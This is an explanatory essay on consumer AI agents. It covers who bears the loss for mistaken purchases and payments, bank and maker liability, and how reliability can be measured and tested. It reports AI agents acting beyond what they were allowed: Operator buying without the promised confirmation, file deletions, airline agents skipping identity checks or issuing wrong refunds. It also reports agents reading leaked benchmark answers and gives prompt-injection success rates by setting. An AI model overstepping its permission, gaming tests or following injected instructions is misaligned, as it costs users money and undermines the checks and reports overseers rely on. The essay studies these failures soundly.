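An agent maker may have no duty to report under this law, which concerns physical injuries. The law also defines a consumer product as an "article", and it is unclear whether software sold on its own is one. The law would be much more likely to cover an agent built into a gas cooker.

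### The same agent with more users

The American vehicle test counts failures, so its result depends much more on the number of users than the EU grid's does. Suppose the test applied to the agent that orders medicine. With a million customers, the agent would place 12 million orders a year and get about 1,200 wrong, close to the 1,503 wheel failures the government projected in *Wheels*. A court would probably call that number significant, given that about six customers a year would be severely injured.

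With 100 customers, the same agent would make about one wrong order every eight years, and a regulator would probably never notice. EU authorities would rate its risk as medium in both cases, if they had good estimates of the probabilities. Counting failures is therefore better at detecting problems in popular products, where failures soon accumulate. The EU grid is more useful for a dangerous product with few users, but it depends on estimates that may be little better than guesses.

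Neither approach requires proof that each unit is faulty, and EU courts can likewise treat a whole series of pacemakers as defective without such proof. In *Wheels*, the government wanted GM to warn the owners of every truck whose wheels had not been replaced, although even on the government's projection about 99.8% of the wheels would have had no documented failure.

A manufacturer can sometimes narrow such a finding by showing that the failures occur only in one distinct kind of use. The court's example was a part that fails in police cars but not in family cars. Similarly, if an agent maker found from its logs that wrong deletions happened only in folders containing links, it might limit its warning to people who have such folders. It could also send an update that makes the agent ask before deleting anything in them.

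## Who bears the loss when an agent buys or pays wrongly

Many mistakes by a consumer's agent cost money but injure nobody. Product safety regulators rarely deal with these, and the EU's new product liability rules exclude purely financial losses such as the price of a wrong flight. The user has to rely instead on contract law, payment rules and consumer law, most of which lawmakers wrote for people who do their own shopping. Under these rules, the user might be able to cancel the purchase, get the money back from a bank or make the agent's maker pay.

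In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, was trying out Operator, an OpenAI agent. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes how it worked in a web browser by viewing screenshots and using a virtual mouse and keyboard. Fowler asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", according to his column, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, and gave it an address and his logins for grocery delivery services. Operator then bought a dozen eggs through Instacart. The database's *Incident 1028* puts the cost at $31.43 and notes that OpenAI had said Operator would ask for confirmation before any purchase.

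OpenAI admitted the mistake. In a statement printed in the NZ Herald's copy of the column, it said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so this was probably not the only time. It also promised to get better at detecting ambiguous situations where the model should ask the user. That suggests the model partly decided when to ask, so the confirmation step may not have been fully independent of the agent it was supposed to check.

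### Whether the purchase is binding

Fowler had not agreed to buy anything, but the shop received an ordinary order from his account. American law usually holds people to such orders. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted since 1999, allows "electronic agents" to form contracts even if no person reviewed their actions. The official comments treat these programs as tools, whose users are generally responsible for the results.

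Under an exception in Section 10 of the Act, a person who makes an error while dealing with a company's automated system can undo the order if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must also notify the company promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used them or benefited from them. The company can't remove this right by contract.

The exception probably doesn't cover the egg purchase. It applies to errors an individual makes when dealing with somebody else's program, and here the buyer's own program made the error. Even if Operator's error counted as Fowler's because Operator was his tool, its opportunity to correct the order at checkout would presumably count as his too. Most online shops show buyers their order before they submit it.

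Where section 10 doesn't help, the ordinary law of mistake applies. When only the buyer was mistaken, they can usually escape the contract only if the seller had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing it would be grossly unfair. An order for a dozen eggs looks normal, but a seller might have reason to know of a mistake if the order were for a thousand dozen, to be delivered to a small flat.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, has a similar test. The person who uses an automated system is normally responsible for its actions, but the other party can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

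1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew this, or should have known it.

Fowler could probably meet the first condition, because OpenAI had said Operator would ask, but he couldn't meet the second, because the shop had no way of knowing what he had typed. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. The European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers, has drafted model rules for consumers' digital assistants that also start by treating an assistant's actions as the consumer's own.

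A high failure rate would do little to change this. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 orders a month from agents and knows that 1% of them are mistakes. It still doesn't know which 100 or so customers didn't want what they ordered. In the English case about infected blood, knowing the general risk was enough to defeat the blood service's defence, but in a contract dispute a court is more likely to ask whether the seller should have noticed the particular mistake. That seems right, since otherwise any agent user could back out of an unwelcome purchase by blaming the agent.

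Cancellation rights are often more useful because nobody has to prove a mistake. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, with exceptions such as perishable food and hotel rooms booked for particular dates. US rules require airlines to either hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours if the customer books at least a week before departure. These rights let users reverse an agent's mistaken purchase if they notice it in time.

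### Whether the bank must return the money

A user who can't cancel the purchase might still ask the bank to reverse the payment as unauthorised. In the United States, Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts. For a stolen card, the limit is $50 if the consumer reports the theft within two business days of learning about it.

Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. Transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave a card or password generally don't count as unauthorised, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. According to the official commentary, a consumer who lets a relative make transfers is fully liable even if the relative exceeds that permission.

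The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, suggests that the limit on liability may not apply when agents are involved, based on the rule about shared cards and passwords. Its members would benefit from that reading, but the argument is plausible. A program is not a "person" under the regulation, so a court might hold that the consumer initiated the payment using a tool. If the court instead treated the agent's maker as the person who initiated it, the bank could argue that the consumer had given the maker the password.

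Fowler's best reply would be that he gave Operator permission to search but never to pay, so it had no payment authority to exceed. But he received the eggs, which a bank could call a benefit. His case would be stronger if the agent had sent $2,000 to a stranger, because he would have received nothing in return.

Under EU law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer didn't, the bank must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day, and a record showing that someone used the right password doesn't necessarily prove consent. UK law is similar. These rules may protect users less than they seem to, because a bank could specify, as part of the agreed form, that a request from an agent counts as consent. A customer who was grossly negligent with a password can also lose the right to a refund, and a bank might argue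 that giving the password to an agent against its terms was grossly negligent.

The bank has a better defence if the agent enters the wrong account number. In the EU and UK, a bank that pays the account it was told to pay is treated as having made the payment correctly, and only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it doesn't. This check could catch many mistaken payments, but an agent might ignore the warning.

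Under card networks' own dispute procedures, a cardholder can typically ask for a refund if the charge was fraudulent, the goods never arrived, or they were not as described. Operator's purchase fits none of these grounds neatly, since nobody stole the card and the eggs arrived as described.

Card networks are now building systems for agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, for example, replaces the card number with a digital token tied to a registered agent, so the bank can see that an agent made the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol goes further by having the user digitally sign a record of what the agent may buy. A signed instruction to find eggs without buying them would have made Fowler's complaint easy to prove, but it would not have settled whether the shop, the bank or OpenAI should pay.

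### Banks' terms for outside agents

On 13 October 2026, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, explained why the bank was blocking outside agents from direct access to customers' accounts (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). He also warned that responsibility for misuse could shift to customers (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers*).

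Citi and Bank of America announced restrictions too (Albu, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, 2026). By late November, JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America were all warning that customers could be liable for their agents' mistakes (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026). Wells Fargo kept its accounts open to agents but changed its terms from 24 November (Wells Fargo, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). The brokerage Robinhood offers accounts designed for agents (American Banker, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

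| Company | Can a customer's outside agent move money? | Position on losses |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No | Customers could be liable |
| Citi | No, though some approved services can read account data | Customers could be liable |
| Bank of America | Restricted until the bank has worked out who is liable | Customers could be liable |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, but the bank may block particular tools | It may treat the agent's requests as the customer's own |
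| Robinhood | Yes, from a separate account with spending limits and an off switch | The customer takes "all risk" for the agent's orders |

Wells Fargo's full agreement, which is blunter than its summary, says the bank treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). The bank has about 70 million digital customers.

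The banks have a fair point, because a bank sees only the payment request, not the conversation that led to it, and it neither built nor chose the agent. If banks had to cover losses caused by any agent their customers might use, they would have a strong reason to ban all agents. But banks also have a commercial interest in keeping agents out. According to Albu, American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

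The federal law behind Regulation E prohibits agreements that waive consumers' rights, so if a court decides that an agent's mistaken payment is unauthorised, a clause in the banks' terms calling it authorised won't defeat the claim. This matters most when a criminal takes over an agent. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, reports that the banks want customers to bear those losses too. The victim should have a better claim than Fowler, because a thief, unlike a shop, sends nothing in return.

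California is examining whether major banks are unfairly making customers bear losses caused by AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect litigation.

Robinhood's terms are as harsh as any other company's, but its spending limits protect customers more than generous terms without limits might. If a customer puts $500 in the separate account and the agent can't borrow, its orders can lose at most $500, whoever is legally responsible.

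### What the agent's maker owes

It makes more sense to claim against the agent's maker than against the bank, because the maker can fix the agent. In the EU, Directive 2019/770 requires digital services to match the contract and to have the qualities and performance that consumers can reasonably expect of services of that type. The supplier's public statements count towards those expectations. A consumer whose agent skipped a promised confirmation would have a strong argument that the service did not meet these requirements.

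The remedies are more limited. The supplier must first put the service right. If it can't or won't, the consumer can ask for a price reduction or, unless the fault is minor, end the contract. Both remedies depend on the price of the service, not the size of the loss. When Operator bought the eggs, it was available only on a $200-a-month plan, so one month's refund would have covered their cost six times over but only a tenth of a mistaken $2,000 payment. The Directive leaves compensation for the rest to national law.

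The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. According to the government's explanatory notes, a reasonable person may expect a complex game or program to have some bugs on release. If a court treated a cloud agent as a service instead, the main question would be whether the maker had used reasonable care and skill. A careful maker with an unreliable agent would therefore prefer it to be treated as a service, because that test concerns the maker's conduct rather than the agent's performance.

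Makers usually try to limit these claims in their terms. Liability caps mainly matter for larger losses, since Replit's cap of at least $100 would have covered a dozen eggs. "As is" clauses are meant to exclude even small losses. European and British law restrict both kinds of term. Suppliers can't contract out of the basic quality requirements, and other standard terms don't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, they create a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage.

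A clause making users responsible for their own vague instructions would probably pass this test, but one making them pay when the agent ignores a safeguard that the maker advertised is much harder to justify. American law has no equivalent general rule for consumer contracts. Courts there usually enforce a harsh term unless it is unconscionable, which is hard to show.

### What companies say about their agents

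The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its own AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death and asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, didn't allow applications after travel.

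Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes from a page or a chatbot. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

*Moffatt* doesn't bind other courts, and it is more useful to a customer misled by a company's AI than to one whose own AI made a mistake. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and the airline lost because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and found one wrong answer in 100,000 might have had a better defence, though the tribunal did not discuss error rates.

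The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes the same general approach. Its guidance of 9 March 2026, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, tells businesses that if an agent they use does something illegal, "you are responsible". This applies even if another company designed or supplied the agent (Taylor Wessing, 2026). RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance compares a business's responsibility for its AI agents with its responsibility for human ones, but is not legally binding. The CMA can still fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaking the underlying law, according to Ashurst's *Free agent?*.

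The guidance is for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. It would apply to a grocer whose agent wrongly refused refunds, but it doesn't allocate the loss when a shopper's own agent buys the wrong groceries.

A company that sells an agent to consumers still has to describe it honestly. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the Commission, independent testing on general-purpose text found it 53% accurate. Workado needed evidence for the 98% figure because it had advertised it, even though no law required the tool to be that accurate.

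The imaginary office agent's figure of 99.99% reliability per action would mislead consumers even though it is true. EU law treats a factually correct claim as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a buying decision. A maker that advertised 99.99% would be less likely to break this law if it also told customers how many serious mistakes to expect in a year.

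### Whether any of these rules tolerates an error rate

None of these rules sets how many wrong purchases an agent may make. The contract and payment rules apply to each transaction separately, so Operator's error rate wouldn't affect whether the order for the eggs was binding or whether the payment was unauthorised.

The rules on service quality are more flexible, since consumers can't reasonably expect complex software to be perfect. Directive 2019/770 lets a supplier depart from the normal standard if it specifically tells the consumer which characteristic falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. A maker could therefore state in the contract that its agent will skip the confirmation step about once in 10,000 purchases, and ask the customer to tick a box accepting this. A general warning in the terms that "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't be enough. Few makers are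 likely to want such a box, and a court could still ask whether the rate was accurate and whether the customer understood it.

The percentages in some payment rules, such as the EU's fraud limits, determine how closely a company is supervised. Visa's monitoring programme also uses a percentage. Since April 2026, it has classed a merchant in the United States or Europe as having excessive problems if fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 in a month and reach 1.5% of its online payments. A merchant below that threshold must still deal with each dispute. The threshold could also affect agents, because a shop whose customers often disputed agents' purchases might block agents to stay below it.

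Relying on customers to claim individually works badly when the losses are small. Suppose a million customers each let an agent make 100 purchases a year, and one purchase in 10,000 is an unwanted order costing $31.43, the price of the eggs. (The other figures are invented.) The agent would make 10,000 unwanted purchases a year, costing $314,300 in total. If a complaint takes 20 minutes and the customer's time is worth $20 an hour, complaining is worthwhile only if the chance of a refund is above about 21%.

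If one customer in ten gets the money back from the maker, the maker pays $31,430 and the customers bear the other $282,870. Suppose a better confirmation step cost $100,000 a year and prevented all of these purchases. It would save the customers almost three times its cost, but the maker would lose money by adding it.

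## How often agents fail today

Most of the failure rates in the examples so far are invented, because no AI company appears to publish how many dangerous actions its agent takes in ordinary use, or how many actions it takes in total. The closest substitutes are test results, which mostly show how often agents leave tasks unfinished, break rules or are successfully attacked.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that can take several steps of web browsing, calculation and file reading to answer. It also attempted 26 tasks from τ-bench, where the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings or issue refunds. A simulated customer makes the requests, and the agent succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should.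 Each model attempted every task five times, for a total of 825 runs on GAIA and 130 on τ-bench.

The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the answer key. Agents scored considerably better without those tasks. Flaws in a benchmark can also raise scores. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website run by the same researchers, agents often went directly to online copies of the GAIA answers until the team blocked access. A test for rare failures needs a much more accurate answer key. If one answer in 1,000 were wrong, a maker checking an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would see about ten false failures for every real one.

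### Succeeding every time

Benchmarks usually report accuracy, the share of runs that succeed. A user who gives an agent the same job every week also cares about the chance that it succeeds on all of k attempts, which researchers write as pass^k. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^5 of 80%. If it instead has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at every task, its accuracy is still 80%, but its pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

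Outcome consistency, the measure built from (2s − 1)², distinguishes these two agents. Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 models on the tracker score between 0.55 and 0.87. An agent would score 0.87 if 3.4% of its runs on every task departed from its usual result for that task, and 0.55 if 13% did. An agent can also score high by failing consistently. The least accurate model, with 17% accuracy, scores 0.80, presumably because it fails most tasks every time.

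Results varied between runs even though the researchers turned off random word selection on the models that allow this. Rounding differences and server load can still change the output, so a maker that replays a reported failure with identical input may not see it again.

Agents tended to choose the same types of action from one run to the next but in a different order. This is harmless for some jobs, but an agent that clears a folder before backing it up loses the files.

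The agents handled failed connections and other technical faults well. Some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, so a maker that tests only one wording of "rename my photos" may learn little about how its agent handles other wordings.

CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds on all three attempts. The best model averaged 58%. On ambiguous requests the best result was 46%, because agents tended to act before checking what the user wanted. Operator failed in much the same way when it bought the eggs.

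Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. In the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The comparison depends partly on the scale, since a rise from 0.69 to 0.87 closes more than half of the gap to a perfect score. The reliability score also leaves out safety, which improved markedly in the newest models, so the finding does not mean that dangerous failures are as common as they were in 2024.

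The researchers also asked each agent, after it had finished, how confident it was in its work. On the airline tasks, most agents' answers separated successful runs from failed ones no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An airline therefore couldn't have relied on most of these agents to flag the bookings a person should check.

### Broken rules in the airline tasks

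The researchers measured safety by having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, check the record of each run for violations. Examples include refunding more than the customer paid, cancelling a booking without being asked, skipping an identity check and giving in to a customer who demands an exception. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

An agent can break a rule and still complete the task, for instance by changing the right booking for a caller whose identity it never checked. Such a run counts as a success in the accuracy figures.

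Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives two safety scores for each of 13 agents. Compliance is the share of runs without a violation. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the runs with a violation, using the same weights as before (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high). Together, the scores give a range for the share of runs with a high-severity violation, but not the exact figure. If the average severity is m, the high-severity share of violating runs is at least (m − 0.5)/0.5, which assumes all the others are medium, and at most (m − 0.25)/0.75, which assumes all the others are low.

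The last column of the table applies these limits to the rounded scores of six agents. It is a calculation, not a published result.

| Task success | Runs with a violation | Average severity | Runs with a high-severity violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 2% | 0.50 | 0 to 0.7% |
| 81% | 3% | 0.75 | 1.5% to 2% |
| 79% | 1% | 0.50 | 0 to 0.3% |
| 72% | 14% | 0.50 | 0 to 5% |
| 68% | 8% | 0.60 | 1.6% to 4% |
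| 42% | 33% | 0.58 | 5% to 15% |

Agents that completed more of their runs generally broke fewer rules. The four that completed half or fewer had violations in 22% to 33% of their runs. But the agent that completed 81% of its runs had about three times as many violations as the one that completed 79%, and its violations were more severe. These differences are based on very few cases, since 3% of 130 runs is about four.

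The severity labels are also more lenient than they sound. The judge scored each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions described 6 to 8 as "high", with exposure of personal information as an example. The researchers, however, counted scores of up to 8 as medium at most, so the high-severity violations they report as rare are roughly those the judge would have called critical. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, and if it wrongly flagged one run in 100, there would be as many false alarms as violations recorded for the best agent.

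If each run included five changes to the database (an invented number), a violation in 1% of runs would mean about one violation per 500 actions, 20 times the rate of the imaginary office agent. The true rate of dangerous failures could be lower, because some violations can't hurt anyone and benchmarks favour difficult requests. It could also be higher for an agent with access to more than bookings and refunds.

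Several newer models have come out since the study. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, but an unsatisfactory draft is usually a safe failure.

### Instructions hidden in content

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads it may follow them. AI companies publish success rates for these attacks in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. VentureBeat reported the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the rates for the later Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

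| Model and setting | Size of the test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | Up to 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, test by the security firm Gray Swan | Up to 15 attempts | 5.5% |
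| Opus 5, same test | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The results for Opus 4.6 depend far more on the setting than on the model. A company that quoted only the coding result would badly mislead people about how the model behaves when it operates a computer through its screen.

Failures also cluster by scenario. If every attempt in the graphical setting had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would be practically certain to succeed. The actual success rate was 78.6%, which suggests that attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and never in others. The safeguards were weak by the standards of functional safety. With 200 attempts allowed, 73% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded still did, whereas a SIL 1 function must fail on less than 10% of demands.

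Opus 5 did much better, although no successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't mean the true rate is zero. These percentages also apply only when somebody attacks. If one web page in 100,000 carried an attack and 2% of attacks worked, an agent would fall for one attack per 5 million pages it read. That rate would rise quickly if attackers found the method profitable.

The agentic safety tests in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 cover prompt injection, malicious uses of coding and computer agents, and automated influence campaigns. All of these involve someone with bad intentions, so the results can't be used to estimate how often agents fail on ordinary requests, for example by losing a customer's holiday photos when asked to rename them.

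### From a time horizon to an hourly failure rate

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours, on largely software tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour.

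It is tempting to turn this into a failure rate per hour. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing, or hazard, during each minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of completing a task of t hours is then

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Since S is one half at 27 hours, λ = ln 2 / 27, or about 0.026 failures per hour. This rate is not a PFH, so it can't be compared with the upper limit for SIL 1, although the number is about 2,600 times as large.

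A PFH counts only dangerous failures, whereas METR counts every task the agent doesn't complete correctly, including those where it merely gives up. Converting one into the other requires two further numbers. If f is the share of tasks that fail, a the share of failed tasks that do harm, and b the share of successful tasks that do harm along the way, the share of all tasks that do harm is

f × a + (1 − f) × b

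Suppose 5% of failed tasks and 1% of successful ones do harm. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks then does harm on 1.8% of all tasks. Raising its success rate to 95% cuts failures to a quarter but reduces harm only to 1.2%, because most of the harm now comes from tasks it completes. METR's time horizon doesn't measure how often either failed or successful tasks do harm.

The hours also differ, because a PFH is measured per hour of operation and the failure rate in Ord's model is measured per hour a person would take to do the same work. If an agent takes three hours to do work that would take a person 27, then 0.026 failures per human hour becomes 0.23 per hour of operation.

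Later data also cast doubt on the constant failure rate. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had already hinted at the problem. It found that models' horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%, while a constant failure rate would make them only 3.1 times shorter. The paper had too little data to estimate a 95% horizon with confidence.

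Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. With a 27-hour horizon, this Weibull curve is

S(t) = e^(−ln 2 × (t/27)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for humans was 0.37. The table compares the two curves for a model with a 27-hour horizon, assuming that 0.6 still applies.

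| Time a person would need | Failures with a constant hazard | Failures with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| 1 hour | 2.5% | 9% |
| 8 hours | 19% | 28% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 81 hours | 88% | 74% |

The curves differ most, by a factor of ten, on the short tasks that an office agent would mostly do. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that the two give lengths that differ by a factor of 20 for tasks that agents complete 99% of the time. Ord calls such high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain".

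Even the decline in hazard may only reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 0.2 per hour and the other half 0.01. The average starts at 0.105. After ten hours the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so the average among the tasks still running is about 0.035, although each task's hazard is unchanged. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that we can't tell from a curve like METR's whether it comes from this kind of mixture or from a hazard that really falls, and that the curve may even be compatible with a hazard that rises.

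Repeated runs help to separate these possibilities. In METR's data, a model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis, which found that the horizon for four successes in a row is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one. If every task of a given length were equally hard, a constant hazard would make the horizon for four successes four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the smaller ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which would mean the hazard rises during a task.

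That conclusion assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments with two openly available models. When the task had twice as many steps, both models made more mistakes on the steps the short and long versions shared. The tasks were artificial, so the effect may be larger or smaller in real work. Still, a maker can't safely estimate failures on a long job by measuring them on short jobs and multiplying by the extra length.

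Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates that a systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 27-hour horizon, this error alone would put the constant-hazard figure anywhere from 0.011 to 0.059.

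### Incidents without a denominator

Accident reports describe real use, unlike benchmarks, but they can't show how often such accidents happen. Nobody outside Anthropic knows, for instance, how many deletion commands Claude Code issued in the month it deleted the developer's 48,218 files.

Suppose a search turned up 100 such accidents in a year. The rate would be 1 in 100,000 if agents had deleted files 10 million times, but 1 in 100 million if they had done so 10 billion times. The count of accidents is also unreliable, since a developer who restores everything from a backup in five minutes has little reason to tell a journalist. If only one accident in 100 became public, both rates would be 100 times higher.

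Waymo's safety figures are more informative because the company publishes the miles its cars have driven along with their crashes. An agent maker could similarly use its logs to report how many payments, deletions and sent messages its agent made, and how many went wrong. Mistakes would be harder to count than crashes, because a log shows that the agent deleted a folder but often not whether the user wanted to keep it. The maker would also need to examine complaints, restored backups and a random sample of actions.

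Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have revealed the weaknesses behind the Replit deletion and Operator's purchase before release, for example by checking whether an agent still obeyed a reworded instruction not to delete data. This is plausible for weaknesses that appear often. But if an agent takes 20 actions per run and fails dangerously on 1 in 10,000 actions, there is only about a 23% chance of seeing a dangerous failure in 130 runs.

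## What testing can prove about a rare failure

An agent can pass 130 test runs and still fail far too often, but a long enough test can show that its failure rate is probably below a chosen limit. Showing this for a limit of 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and for a limit of 1 in a million it takes about 3 million. These numbers depend on assumptions that are much harder to meet for an agent than for a shutdown valve.

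### How many trials a limit needs

If an agent fails dangerously with probability p on each action, independently of the others, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that an agent with failure rate p would pass by luck at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

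The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

A test can also allow one failure, but it then needs more trials. The chance of at most one failure is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), which falls to 5% when n is about 4.7/p. The last column of the table shows how long one copy of the imaginary office agent would take to complete the failure-free test at 40 actions an hour.

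| Limit on p | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails | Time for the failure-free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 299 | 473 | 7.5 hours |
| 10^-4 | About 30,000 | About 47,400 | 31 days |
| 10^-6 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million | 8.5 years |
| 10^-9 | About 3 billion | About 4.7 billion | 8,500 years |

The maker has to decide before the test begins how many failures to allow. Suppose it plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 if it sees one failure. An agent that fails on exactly 1 action in 100 would pass under this procedure 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

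The 95% means that an agent whose true failure rate is at or above the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that an agent that passed has a 95% chance of being below the limit. Agents well below the limit can also fail. An agent whose true failure rate is half the limit would pass only 22% of the time, and to pass 95% of the time it would need a rate of about 1/58 of the limit.

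### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the test requests match the operational profile (the mix of requests in real use), that trials are independent, that the judge detects every failure, and that customers use the version the maker tested. If any of these assumptions is false, an agent whose failure rate is far above the limit can pass.

Suppose an agent fails on 1 in 100 actions in folders that contain links, and never fails elsewhere. If 1 in 1,000 real actions involves a folder with links, the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. In a test without any such folders, the agent would complete 3 million trials without failing. That result would support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in a million, which is ten times too low.

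*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example of how much the mix of questions matters. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, about 87% of the answers would be correct. With the opposite mix, about 59% would be correct. Phrasing can matter as much as subject. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved an older open model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

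Benchmarks seldom copy real use, because their designers often look for hard cases that expose weaknesses. That helps developers find faults but doesn't show how often those faults cause failures in real use. In a 1984 study of large IBM programs, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

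Trials are not independent when they share something that affects the result. The agent in the earlier example fails on 1 action in 10,000 on average, but only for the 1 user in 100 with an unusual folder layout. If the trials were independent, it would pass a 30,000-trial test about 5% of the time. If all the trials use folders from the same 20 users, it passes about 82% of the time, because that is the chance that none of the 20 has the unusual layout.

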